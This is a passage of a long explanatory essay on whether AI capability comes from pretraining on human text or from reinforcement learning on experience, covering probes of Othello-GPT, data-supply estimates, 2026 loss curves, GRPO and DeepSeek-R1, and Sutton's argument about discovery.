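They then trained a smaller network, called a probe, to read the position from the first network's internal activity. At best, the probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with roughly a quarter when the first network had random weights. A probe might find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the internal activity until the probe's output showed that a disc had changed colour. The network's predictions switched to moves that were legal on the edited board, even for positions that no real game could reach. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg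 later found that the network recorded each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, not as black or white, which made its encoding simpler than it had seemed.

So a system trained only to continue recorded sequences can build and use a model of what produced them. This is a counterexample to the idea that predicting what someone will write next can never amount to modelling the world.

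"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" (2025), a follow-up by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, reported less favorable results. The researchers trained networks further to output the whole Othello board. When a network got squares wrong, its mistaken board often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one, so it had learned which moves were possible better than where the discs were. The researchers also trained a transformer on the orbits of planets. It predicted their positions very well, but when it was trained further to estimate the forces on the planets, it did not recover Newton's law of gravity.

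Training on sequences seems to teach a model as much about the world as it needs for its predictions, and sometimes no more. Human text is far more varied than lists of Othello moves, so predicting it should require a richer world model, though one that should still have gaps where shortcuts work. Othello-GPT also does not answer Sutton's complaint about goals, because it learned which moves were legal from random games, and nothing in its training rewarded winning.

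### Claims that general AI already exists

Some people think the ability that models gain from prediction already counts as general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, and Peter Norvig, co-author of the field's standard textbook, argued this in "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" (October 2023). They assessed generality on five dimensions: the topics a system can discuss, the tasks it can do, the modalities it can handle (such as images and sound), the languages it can use, and its "instructability", which includes learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Older AI systems did the jobs their designers had chosen in advance, but the leading models of 2023 were competent at tasks nobody had specifically trained them for. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought this was the threshold that mattered. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was very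 limited by later standards but already general-purpose.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all at the University of California San Diego, made a similar case in *Nature* in February 2026, under the title "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear". They count a system as generally intelligent if it has abilities across enough domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and performs well enough within them. It need not be perfect, do everything, think like a human or surpass humans, since no individual person would meet all of those standards. We judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, and Chen and colleagues want us to judge machines the same way. Their evidence includes an experiment in which people talked by text with a human and a machine for five minutes and took GPT-4.5 for the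 human 73% of the time.

They also answer a list of objections, several of them close to Sutton's. They say a system has a world model if it can answer questions about what would happen in different circumstances, and that language models can predict that a glass dropped on a tiled floor will probably shatter and a pillow won't. They accept that models don't set their own goals, but think an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. This was not the usual view among researchers. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI.

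If "general" means broad, Chen and colleagues are right, and the systems have improved since they wrote. But they reach this conclusion partly by leaving out the abilities the experience-first camp cares about most. An oracle could meet their standard and still be useless as a year-long Spanish tutor, because neither essay requires a system to keep learning for months or to complete a paid job to a client's satisfaction.

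Even if general AI exists, it doesn't follow that human data produced it. By 2026, the best systems had been trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, so their abilities can't show what pretraining did on its own. The models described in the 2023 essay are better evidence, although they were much weaker. Their developers had used reinforcement learning mainly to make them follow instructions and please raters, so most of their breadth must have come from text.

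### Is there enough text left?

Silver and Sutton could accept all of this and still think the approach can't go much further, because people have written a limited amount of text. The best-known estimates of that amount come from "Will we run out of data?", by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. Their 2024 version puts the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and repeated training on the same text. If training sets kept growing at their usual rate, developers would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. In the 2022 version, Villalobos and colleagues had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026.

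By the end of 2024, many people in the field thought training on human data had reached its limit. That December, Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that "pre-training as we know it will end", and compared data to a fossil fuel because there is only one internet. A few months later, Silver and Sutton wrote that progress was slowing, which was already a common opinion.

OpenAI's figures show why the belief that pretraining had plateaued was common. In the series it published in November 2026, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, a model almost three years older, as Don't Worry About the Vase points out. For most of those three years, "plateau" was a fair description of what OpenAI released, although Raschka takes the whole series as proof that pretraining never plateaued and was merely boring. The main exception was GPT-4.5, which was larger and had a lower loss. This suggests that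 a bigger model could still learn more from the text.

The number of tokens is also a poor measure of how much a model can learn from them. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model design and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models using different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The later collections drew on scrapes of the whole internet and used much better filtering, sometimes with a classifier trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

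Patel and Han warn that this may not hold for large models. A small model has limited capacity, so the quality of its training data matters a lot, whereas a large one can learn what is useful from huge amounts of mediocre text. They also point out that the gains from curating a fixed collection are limited. They say frontier models are trained on hundreds of trillions of tokens, which, if taken literally, is about the size of the entire stock of text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. Developers may well be running out of easily available text, but the argument depends on whether their models have stopped improving at prediction.

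### The acceleration of 2026

OpenAI's series covers 13 base models, which are models that have been through pretraining only. Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the series that meet in February 2026. The first line gives an improvement of 0.022 a year and the second gives 0.156, about seven times as much. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76, the level at which mathematical results began to appear, would have taken OpenAI nearly seven years at the first rate and about one year at the second.

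The exact multiple depends on how you fit the lines. METR now estimates it at between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

An acceleration of any size is surprising, because Cotra and Denain note that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. A scaling law is a formula fitted to the losses of many training runs, typically of the form

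L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is the computation used in training, E is a floor that no amount of computation can get below, and A and α are constants. As an illustration, suppose a model is 0.50 above the floor and α is 0.05. Ten times the computation brings it to about 0.45 above, and another tenfold increase to about 0.40. The second step is slightly smaller than the first, and the steps keep shrinking. If computation had simply kept growing at its usual pace, the line should have flattened.

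One explanation is that AI has begun to speed up research on AI. Huxiu reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A researcher who worked on pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra said that a key insight came from discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

A more mundane explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls it common knowledge that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The model dates from around March 2026, almost exactly when METR's line bends. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements and had plenty of spare computing power. gw doesn't claim to know this,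 but thinks it should be the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

The published values fit this account well. Loss fell by about 0.08 in roughly a year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so OpenAI had seen a fast fall before. The rate before 2026 looks slow because it includes the long flat stretch after GPT-4. If you ignore the bend and spread the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 over the time since GPT-4's release, the average is between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, which is about twice the pre-2026 rate instead of seven times it.

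The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data to test on. A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could also have distorted the curve when OpenAI moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. If a model needs 270 units of information to encode a file and the old tokenizer cuts it into 300 tokens, the loss is 0.90 per token. If the new tokenizer cuts the same file into 250 tokens, the loss is 1.08, although the model predicts the file just as well. Without a correction, the switch would have hidden some of the progress made in 2024 and so exaggerated the later acceleration. It could not have produced the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

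Ord also objects to using code as the test, because developers now put more emphasis on code in training. A model might improve on OpenAI's codebase without improving much on anything else. The best reply comes from *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, in which Ivanov studied other companies' open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He measured their log-perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all dating from after the models' training data ended. The three measures correlated strongly, and the choice among them hardly changed his results. That makes Ord's objection less worrying, though it can't rule out that OpenAI emphasized code in training more than those companies did.

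Anthropic's data is more informative about the catching-up explanation. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December 2026. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster during 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was relatively flat. The two companies used different test data, so nobody can compare the values directly. But the shapes of the curves suggest that much of the bend in OpenAI's reflects the company's recovery from its own difficulties, with perhaps a smaller acceleration that both companies share.

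The argument about human data doesn't depend much on which explanation is right. Pretraining apparently never stalled at Anthropic, and at OpenAI it stalled and then resumed. You wouldn't expect either pattern if the useful text had run out in 2024.

### How much progress comes from elsewhere

Lower loss is only part of why models have improved. Ivanov mainly wanted to measure how much models improve when their loss stays the same. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters (weights). He used each model's release date and its base model's log-perplexity to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Together, the two explained 90% of the variation in the scores.

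At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. The improvement unrelated to log-perplexity was therefore 52% as fast as the overall improvement, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to closed frontier models.

Techkoll reports that Kaplan saw large-scale reinforcement learning raise the scores of Anthropic's models on the same index but hardly change their loss, a pattern also seen in OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of four measures of capability sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared. Progress on the fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, continued at its old pace. In WeirdML, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and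 no other tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on conditions like these. If that is the reason, the gains from reinforcement learning were less general than those from pretraining, which is a point in favour of human data.

OpenAI's loss was flat until early 2026 and then fell, but the capability indexes show no matching change in trend. METR's researchers suggest, in a note that Techkoll describes, that models also differ in how much they gain from using extra output tokens to reason at greater length. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from such gains while its loss was flat, and more from lower loss afterwards, so the total rose fairly smoothly. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025.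 Both might reflect the same jump from reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI.

These findings are hard to reconcile with a strong version of Pachocki's view, in which everything after pretraining merely uses what is already there. If half of the improvement comes at a fixed loss, then how well a model compresses data can't fully measure its intelligence. Pachocki could reply that good compression makes the other half possible, and nobody has tested this at the frontier by giving a poor base model the same later training. The other half also isn't all learning from experience, because later training includes plenty of imitation, such as fine-tuning on good answers written by people or stronger models.

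### What is in the corpus now

The phrase "human data" has also become less accurate. Epoch AI describes a shift from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks that developers want their models to do well. Some of this text comes from distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from and took about 3% as much computation to train. OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions on data, including new material that they pay people to produce.

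Training on model-written text can make models worse. In *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described training a series of language models, each on text from the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and by the ninth generation a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. But Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models don't collapse like this if each generation keeps the original human text and adds the synthetic text to it. Developers can also discard bad outputs, so Shumailov's experiment is better read as evidence of a risk than as a prediction. It is less clear how much synthetic text can add to the training data of frontier models, and Patel and Han leave the question open.

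A corpus like this is still static during any one training run, but developers update it between generations of models through a slow form of feedback. They see what the current model gets wrong, buy or generate text to fix it, and train the next model on the result.

Model-written text can also contain the results of trial and error. Suppose a model tries 500 ways of fixing a bug, one passes the tests, and the developer adds it to the next pretraining corpus. The next model learns the fix by imitation. Its lower loss on code looks like progress in pretraining, but the knowledge came from acting in an environment and seeing what worked. Silver and Sutton expected developers to outgrow synthetic data from a fixed procedure, but a procedure that uses the newest model each time isn't fixed.

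Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the 2026 corpora was produced this way. The larger the share, the weaker the recent fall in loss is as evidence of what human data alone can do.

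## The case for human data first and reinforcement learning on long tasks after

The leading laboratories first pretrain models on recorded data, then have them learn from experience through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and they have been making those tasks longer. Defenders of this method agree with Sutton that most future learning should come from experience. But they think an agent without pretraining would succeed at hard tasks so rarely that it would have almost nothing to learn from.

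### Imitation as very short reinforcement learning

Patel's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025) describes imitation as reinforcement learning with an episode one token long. The model guesses the next token and receives a reward based on how well it predicted the real one.

The comparison is mathematically close. Suppose a model gives the recorded token a probability of p. In a one-token game that pays 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is also p. The two methods then push the weights in these directions:

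imitation: ∇ log p

one-token RL: ∇p = p · ∇ log p

Imitation and RL push the model in the same direction, but the RL push is smaller on average by a factor of p, the model's probability of producing the right answer. In another essay, Patel imagines an untrained model that assigns "blue" a 0.001% probability of following "The sky is". Imitation gives it the answer immediately. With RL, it would guess "halcyon", then "serendipity", and so on through a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so the average push towards "blue" would be 100,000 times weaker.

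Patel accepts Sutton's objection that the model only learns what a person would say, but he cares more about whether pretraining helps the model learn from real results later. He thinks it obviously does, because nobody could have used RL to train a model from scratch to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Patel also borrows Sutskever's comparison of human data to fossil fuel. Sutskever meant it as a warning about limits, but Patel points out that using a fuel that will run out isn't necessarily a mistake. Nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels, and coal and oil supplied cheap energy in between. He expects that someone will eventually find a general method that learns from scratch and beats everything trained on human data, but he doesn't think the first general AI has to use it.

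### The odds of an accidental success

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, with 50 options at each step, and only one sequence works. An agent that picks at random succeeds with probability

(1/50)²⁰ ≈ 10⁻³⁴

A model choosing at random would have had only about a one in 20 million chance of solving the task even once if it had made a billion attempts a second since the Big Bang. A model that has learned enough from human text to make each of the 20 choices correctly 90% of the time solves it in about 12% of attempts (0.9²⁰). Reinforcement learning can then make the choices in those successful attempts more likely.

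These numbers exaggerate the problem, since most real tasks have many solutions and let you correct mistakes. Self-play avoids the problem in some games. In Go, one side wins every game, however badly both play, so the program has something to learn from the start. Patel notes that self-play keeps the success rate near 50%, where a win or a loss is most informative. Repairing a database has no built-in opponent, so AlphaZero is weaker evidence about open-ended tasks than it first appears.

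OpenAI's early work on agents supports the same conclusion. Shunyu Yao, a researcher there, recounts it in *The Second Half* (April 2025), where he divides RL into the algorithm, the environment and prior knowledge. Researchers spent decades on algorithms. OpenAI then put a lot of effort into environments, including Gym, a standard collection of games, and Universe, an attempt to turn the internet into a game. It hoped that good algorithms would produce a general digital agent in these environments. Its RL agents mastered the video game Dota and controlled a robotic hand, but they never came close to using a computer or navigating the web, and training in one domain did not make them better in another. Yao thinks the missing part was prior knowledge, which came from language pretraining and had nothing to do with RL.

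Pretraining alone was not enough either. In 2019 Yao built CALM, an agent for text adventure games, on top of GPT-2. The agent needed millions of RL steps to improve at a single game and couldn't transfer what it learned to others. Yao noticed that people do better at new games because they can think before acting. A player in a dungeon might reason that they need a weapon, that a locked chest may contain one, and that they should look for the chest.

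In classical RL theory, letting an agent think like this should make it perform worse. Yao compares it to adding infinitely many empty boxes to a choice between two boxes, one of which contains a million dollars. Thoughts are like the empty boxes because there are endless thoughts to try and none of them changes the world. But a model trained on human writing is already more likely to produce useful thoughts. Yao admits he can't fully explain why this works so well. His ranking still helps explain the history, and he says that with pretraining and reasoning in place, the choice of RL algorithm may be the most trivial part.

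### Animals and ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, argues in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that animals don't start from nothing either. This is his answer to the objection, which Sutton would raise, that squirrels manage without reading the internet. A baby zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which it couldn't do if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained RL agent does. Evolution has already given it most of what it needs to run. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" because developers can't rerun evolution but can use the internet to give a model its starting point.

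He thinks the result is a different kind of intelligence, more like a ghost than an animal, because it is an imperfect copy distilled from human documents. More RL might make these ghosts more like animals, or they might stay different, as planes are from birds, and still be very useful.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel points out a weakness in the analogy with evolution. The human genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so the genome is too small to hold anything like a pretrained model. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good learning rules, and that children do the equivalent of pretraining after birth. They also need far less language. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while a frontier model trains on tens or hundreds of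 trillions.

The zebra example shows that a genome can hold a very good starting point for running, but it doesn't explain how a teenager learns chemistry from one textbook. So pretraining may solve the same problem as evolution, but much less efficiently.

### How group relative policy optimisation works

Once a model sometimes succeeds at a task, developers need a way to make it succeed more often. The best-known public method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in their 2024 paper "DeepSeekMath". Older methods train a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO saves that computation by comparing several attempts at the same problem.

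Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5. The correct answer is 1. One round of training goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers, here four, each with its own reasoning.
2. A program checks the final answers, giving a reward of 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. GRPO calculates an advantage for each answer, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group.
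4. Training makes every token in an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage less likely.
5. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

With right-or-wrong rewards, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

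If one of the four answers is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433.

| Final answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

GRPO also limits how far one round can move the model. With a typical limit of 20%, if a token in the right answer starts with a probability of 0.30, GRPO stops pushing that probability up once it reaches 0.36. A separate penalty helps keep the model close to a reference copy of itself.

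If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A model with a 12% chance of success on each answer produces both right and wrong answers in about 40% of groups of four and about 87% of groups of 16. This is one reason developers sample so many answers. Patel says that models make hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

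Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, it gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. In a group of 64 answers with only one right, that answer gets an advantage of about 7.9, while each right answer in an evenly split group gets 1. The original method also tends to favour longer answers. *OR Else* (2026) describes a later version, Dr. GRPO, that corrects this.

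### DeepSeek-R1 and what followed

DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. It first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying RL to its pretrained V3 model without showing it examples of good reasoning. RL raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). The score reached 86.7% when the model answered each question many times and submitted the most common answer. According to Nature Asia, a later version of DeepSeek's R1 paper, published in *Nature*, gave R1-Zero's score as 77.9%.

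R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added stages of supervised training to make the final R1, which scored 79.8%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also reports a score of 39.2% for the finished V3 model, after its own post-training. That is a fairer baseline than 15.6%, and the improvement over it is still large.

These scores are now out of date, but R1 is still the clearest public demonstration of the method. R1-Zero learned to reason without human demonstrations of reasoning, but it started from a model pretrained on human text that could already solve about one AIME problem in six. DeepSeek also found that smaller models did better when they were trained to imitate R1's reasoning than when they were trained with the same RL.

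Developers have since put more work into mid-training, the stage between pretraining and RL. The model still predicts the next token, but on text that resembles the work it will do later, such as records of agents using software. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose RL stage was short compared with the training before it. The report suggests that pretraining and mid-training supplied most of the model's latent ability and that RL made the model use it more reliably.

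A controlled experiment from November 2026 supports imitation even more strongly. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 synthetic tasks that involve diagnosing failures in AI training runs. A model trained on 1,200 worked examples scored 0.785 on the hard tasks. With 15 steps of GRPO and no examples, the same model scored 0.314, compared with 0.311 before training. Adding 60 steps of GRPO after the examples raised the score on familiar kinds of task by 0.22 points, too little to distinguish from zero, and on unfamiliar kinds by 0.33 points. The model repeated most of its remaining mistakes in every attempt, so GRPO had few differences between attempts to learn from.

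Those were short training runs in one narrow domain, and the examples had left little for RL to improve, so RL may still help on other tasks. But the experiment shows that the benefit of adding RL after human data has to be tested on each kind of task.

### Why long tasks are harder

A prior that works well on a short task can be useless on a long one. The model that was right 90% of the time per step had a 12% chance of completing 20 steps. On a task with 300 steps, its chance would be about two in 100 trillion. To have a 12% chance again, it would need to be right 99.3% of the time per step. Longer tasks therefore require a much better prior, or an agent that can notice and repair its own mistakes.

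Credit assignment, which means working out which actions earned the reward, also gets harder. GRPO builds its update from each attempt like this:

g = A · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gave to the action it took at step t. The same advantage, A, multiplies every term. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and fails because one of them deleted the wrong file, the update discourages the other 9,999 as well. StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast* quotes Karpathy calling this "sucking supervision through a straw".

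Over many attempts the harmless actions should average out, because they appear in successes as well as failures. But if their random contributions are roughly independent, the variance of the update grows in proportion to the number of actions. With 100 times as many actions per attempt, a developer would need about 100 times as many attempts for an equally reliable update. Each attempt would also take about 100 times as much computation, so the total would rise about 10,000-fold. In practice it may rise less, since many of a model's tokens are so predictable that they add little noise.

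One remedy is to give rewards along the way. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model wrote programs in Dafny, a language that lets software prove a program correct. It got partial credit for programs that built successfully but failed the proof. The model's reward rose quickly, but this didn't show that it had become better at writing provably correct programs. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes a more careful reward, which penalises an agent for guessing before it has enough evidence, even if the guess is right. This reward gave a useful training signal where the final outcome alone helped little, but it requires tasks where researchers can calculate exactly what the agent should believe.

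Sutton's temporal-difference learning is another remedy, but so far it has worked less well for language models than for games. Beren (2026) writes in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* that simpler GRPO-style methods outperform the value functions developers have tried.

GRPO is also hard to apply to agents that learn in the world, because it compares attempts that begin from the same point. That is easy to arrange with a mathematics problem or a copy of a codebase, but an AI tutor can't teach the same pupil the same year of Spanish four times. It could teach four different pupils, but one might do better because of a good memory rather than better teaching.

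### How inefficient is it?

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second for 12 hours, about 2.2 million tokens, and then passes or fails one test. The result carries at most one bit of information, or about 0.08 bits an hour. If the model instead spent those hours training on recorded text at the same speed, and each token carried 3 bits, it could receive 540,000 bits an hour, about 6.5 million times as much.

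Running 1,000 agents at once would produce 1,000 results at 1,000 times the cost, but no single attempt would finish sooner. If training needed 500 updates, each based on new attempts by the latest model, it would take at least 250 days.

The 3 bits come from Toby Ord's estimate in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by Oxford AIGI. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry about 16 bits, but a well-trained model can predict most of each token from its context, which leaves about 3. Ord compared this with less than one bit per 10,000 tokens for the reasoning models of the time, and less than one bit per million for longer agent tasks. He concluded that the move to RL had reduced the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. He described these figures as limits on what a model could learn, and noted that some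 bits are worth much more than others.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published graphs to compare longer thinking with more RL training. Letting a model think for 100 times as long raised its score on mathematics problems from about 20% to 80%, and Ord estimates that achieving the same gain with more RL would take 10,000 times the training compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) advises caution about that estimate because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, there were few data points, and a better algorithm has since produced more than twice GRPO's rate of improvement in smaller experiments.

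A more basic problem with counting bits is that it ignores how much of the information is relevant to the task. The calculation Hernandez (2025) discusses takes 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards provide at most 40 kilobytes of information, less than a typical photograph. Yet Beren says RL often produces large gains within a few hundred or thousand updates, and sometimes within ten. Beren's explanation is that most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with any particular task, whereas a pass or fail is entirely about the task. As evidence, Beren says that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than RL, although imitation gives feedback on every token. Beren offers this explanation as speculation and reports no new experiments, but it accounts for the fast gains, which Ord's estimate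 doesn't.

It also explains why the order of training matters. A few bits of relevant information are enough for a model that can already nearly do the task, but far too few for one that has to learn language from scratch. Ord's estimate is therefore a better argument against learning from reward alone than against using RL after pretraining.

Ord suspected that RL would produce narrower abilities, as it had in DeepMind's game-playing programs. The three measures on which Epoch AI found faster progress were concentrated in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. This fits Ord's suspicion but doesn't prove it, because developers chose to train on those subjects.

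To address the shortage of bits, Sutton proposes that agents learn from everything they observe. Developers of language models have begun to try this. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has trained agents on the outputs of their tools as well as on the final reward, so that an agent learns what happens when it runs code even if it fails the whole task. Researchers had told Patel that the simplest version of this didn't work well. If a better version does, those who favor starting with human data will have adopted one of Sutton's main proposals without giving up pretraining.

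### Does human data lock researchers in?

Sutton objects to this approach on historical grounds. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly because researchers get locked into it.

Go is a good test because DeepMind tried both approaches. AlphaGo, which was first trained on human games, beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. By October 2017, DeepMind had published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without them. As Sutton says, the approach that used human data was eventually surpassed. But starting with human data didn't stop DeepMind from abandoning it about a year and a half later.

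By contrast, human data helped in StarCraft II, a strategy game with hidden information and far more possible actions. "Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning" (2019) describes AlphaStar, which Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind trained on recordings of human games before it played against versions of itself. AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of active human players, and did much worse when the researchers removed the human data. In computer use, OpenAI tried RL from scratch first and agents built on human text later replaced it, which is the reverse of Sutton's pattern.

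So "always" is wrong, at least since deep learning took over. Sutton's case about money and habit is stronger. Patel describes an industry that earns billions of dollars a year hiring people to produce examples for models, including lawyers who write realistic merger documents and specialists who turn old files into polished Word documents. Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if developers were close to a system that learned like a person, this way of building in skills would have no future. Karpathy, who defends pretraining, also thinks the laboratories may be spending too much effort exploiting what already works.

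It may still be a sensible business decision. No one would hire a person who needed hundreds of teachers to learn to format a document, but a developer can spread the cost of training one model over billions of uses. But Patel doesn't expect the method to last forever. He thinks that if language models become the first general AI, the successors they build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

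## Can systems trained on human data discover what people do not know?

Silver and Sutton argue that imitation alone probably can't take a system beyond the people it imitates. The obvious test is discovery. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics, and all the leading systems start from human data. It is much less clear which part of their training, or of how people run them, produced the discoveries.

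### Sutton's argument that good output is copied and new output is random

In a speech in June 2026, Sutton argued that ordinary generative AI can't do real science. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he began with an old researchers' joke about a paper that is both novel and good, except that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. He thinks this describes a system trained only on examples:

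1. The system learns to produce output that resembles its examples.
2. When the output is good, the credit usually belongs to the examples.
3. When the output is truly new, it has left the examples behind, and it is new only by chance. On factual questions, people call this hallucination.
4. The system can't tell which of its new outputs are good, so it can't keep those and build on them.

Sutton divides discovery into variation, evaluation and selective retention, which means trying many things, finding out which are good and keeping those. He thinks evolution, science and reinforcement learning work this way. Generative models supply the variation but not the evaluation, so a valuable new idea "flickers away and is lost". The evaluation can come from a person who picks the best of several images, or from a checkmate, a valid proof or a program that runs.

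Sutton's criticism applies only to models that don't evaluate their own output as they run. He lists AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaFold, AlphaProof and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, among the systems "capable of true creativity and true discovery". He also allows that a language model can be part of such a system if developers add search, tools, a verifier or RL. That is a big concession, since nine months earlier he had told Patel that language models start "in the wrong place".

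### Does new output have to be random?

The third step of the argument is wrong as it stands. A model that has learned to add can give the right answer to 48,271 + 96,354 even if nobody has written that sum down. Othello-GPT still made almost no illegal moves in games whose openings its developers had removed from the training data. These outputs are new and good, and nothing evaluated them before the models produced them. The models applied a learned rule to a case they hadn't seen.

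New combinations can be good for the same reason. If mathematicians have described 10,000 techniques, there are about 50 million pairs, most of which nobody has tried. A model that has learned what each technique does can do much better than chance at guessing which pairs suit a problem. The techniques still came from people, as Sutton could reply, but most human research also applies known methods to new cases, and he presumably wouldn't deny that it contains discoveries.

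AlphaFold, from his own list, is an awkward example for him because DeepMind trained it mainly on a static corpus of protein structures that laboratories had already measured. In a blind contest in 2020, the organisers compared its predictions with unpublished structures, and many of the predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. AlphaFold does estimate how reliable each prediction is, which is a kind of evaluation, but it learned to do that from recorded data too.

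Sutton's point about evaluation is much better. On a hard problem, even well-informed guesses are nearly always wrong. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's attempted proofs is valid. Reading a single attempt would teach us almost nothing. But 10,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of including at least one valid proof, which a proof checker can identify.

### The mathematical results of 2026

In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...".

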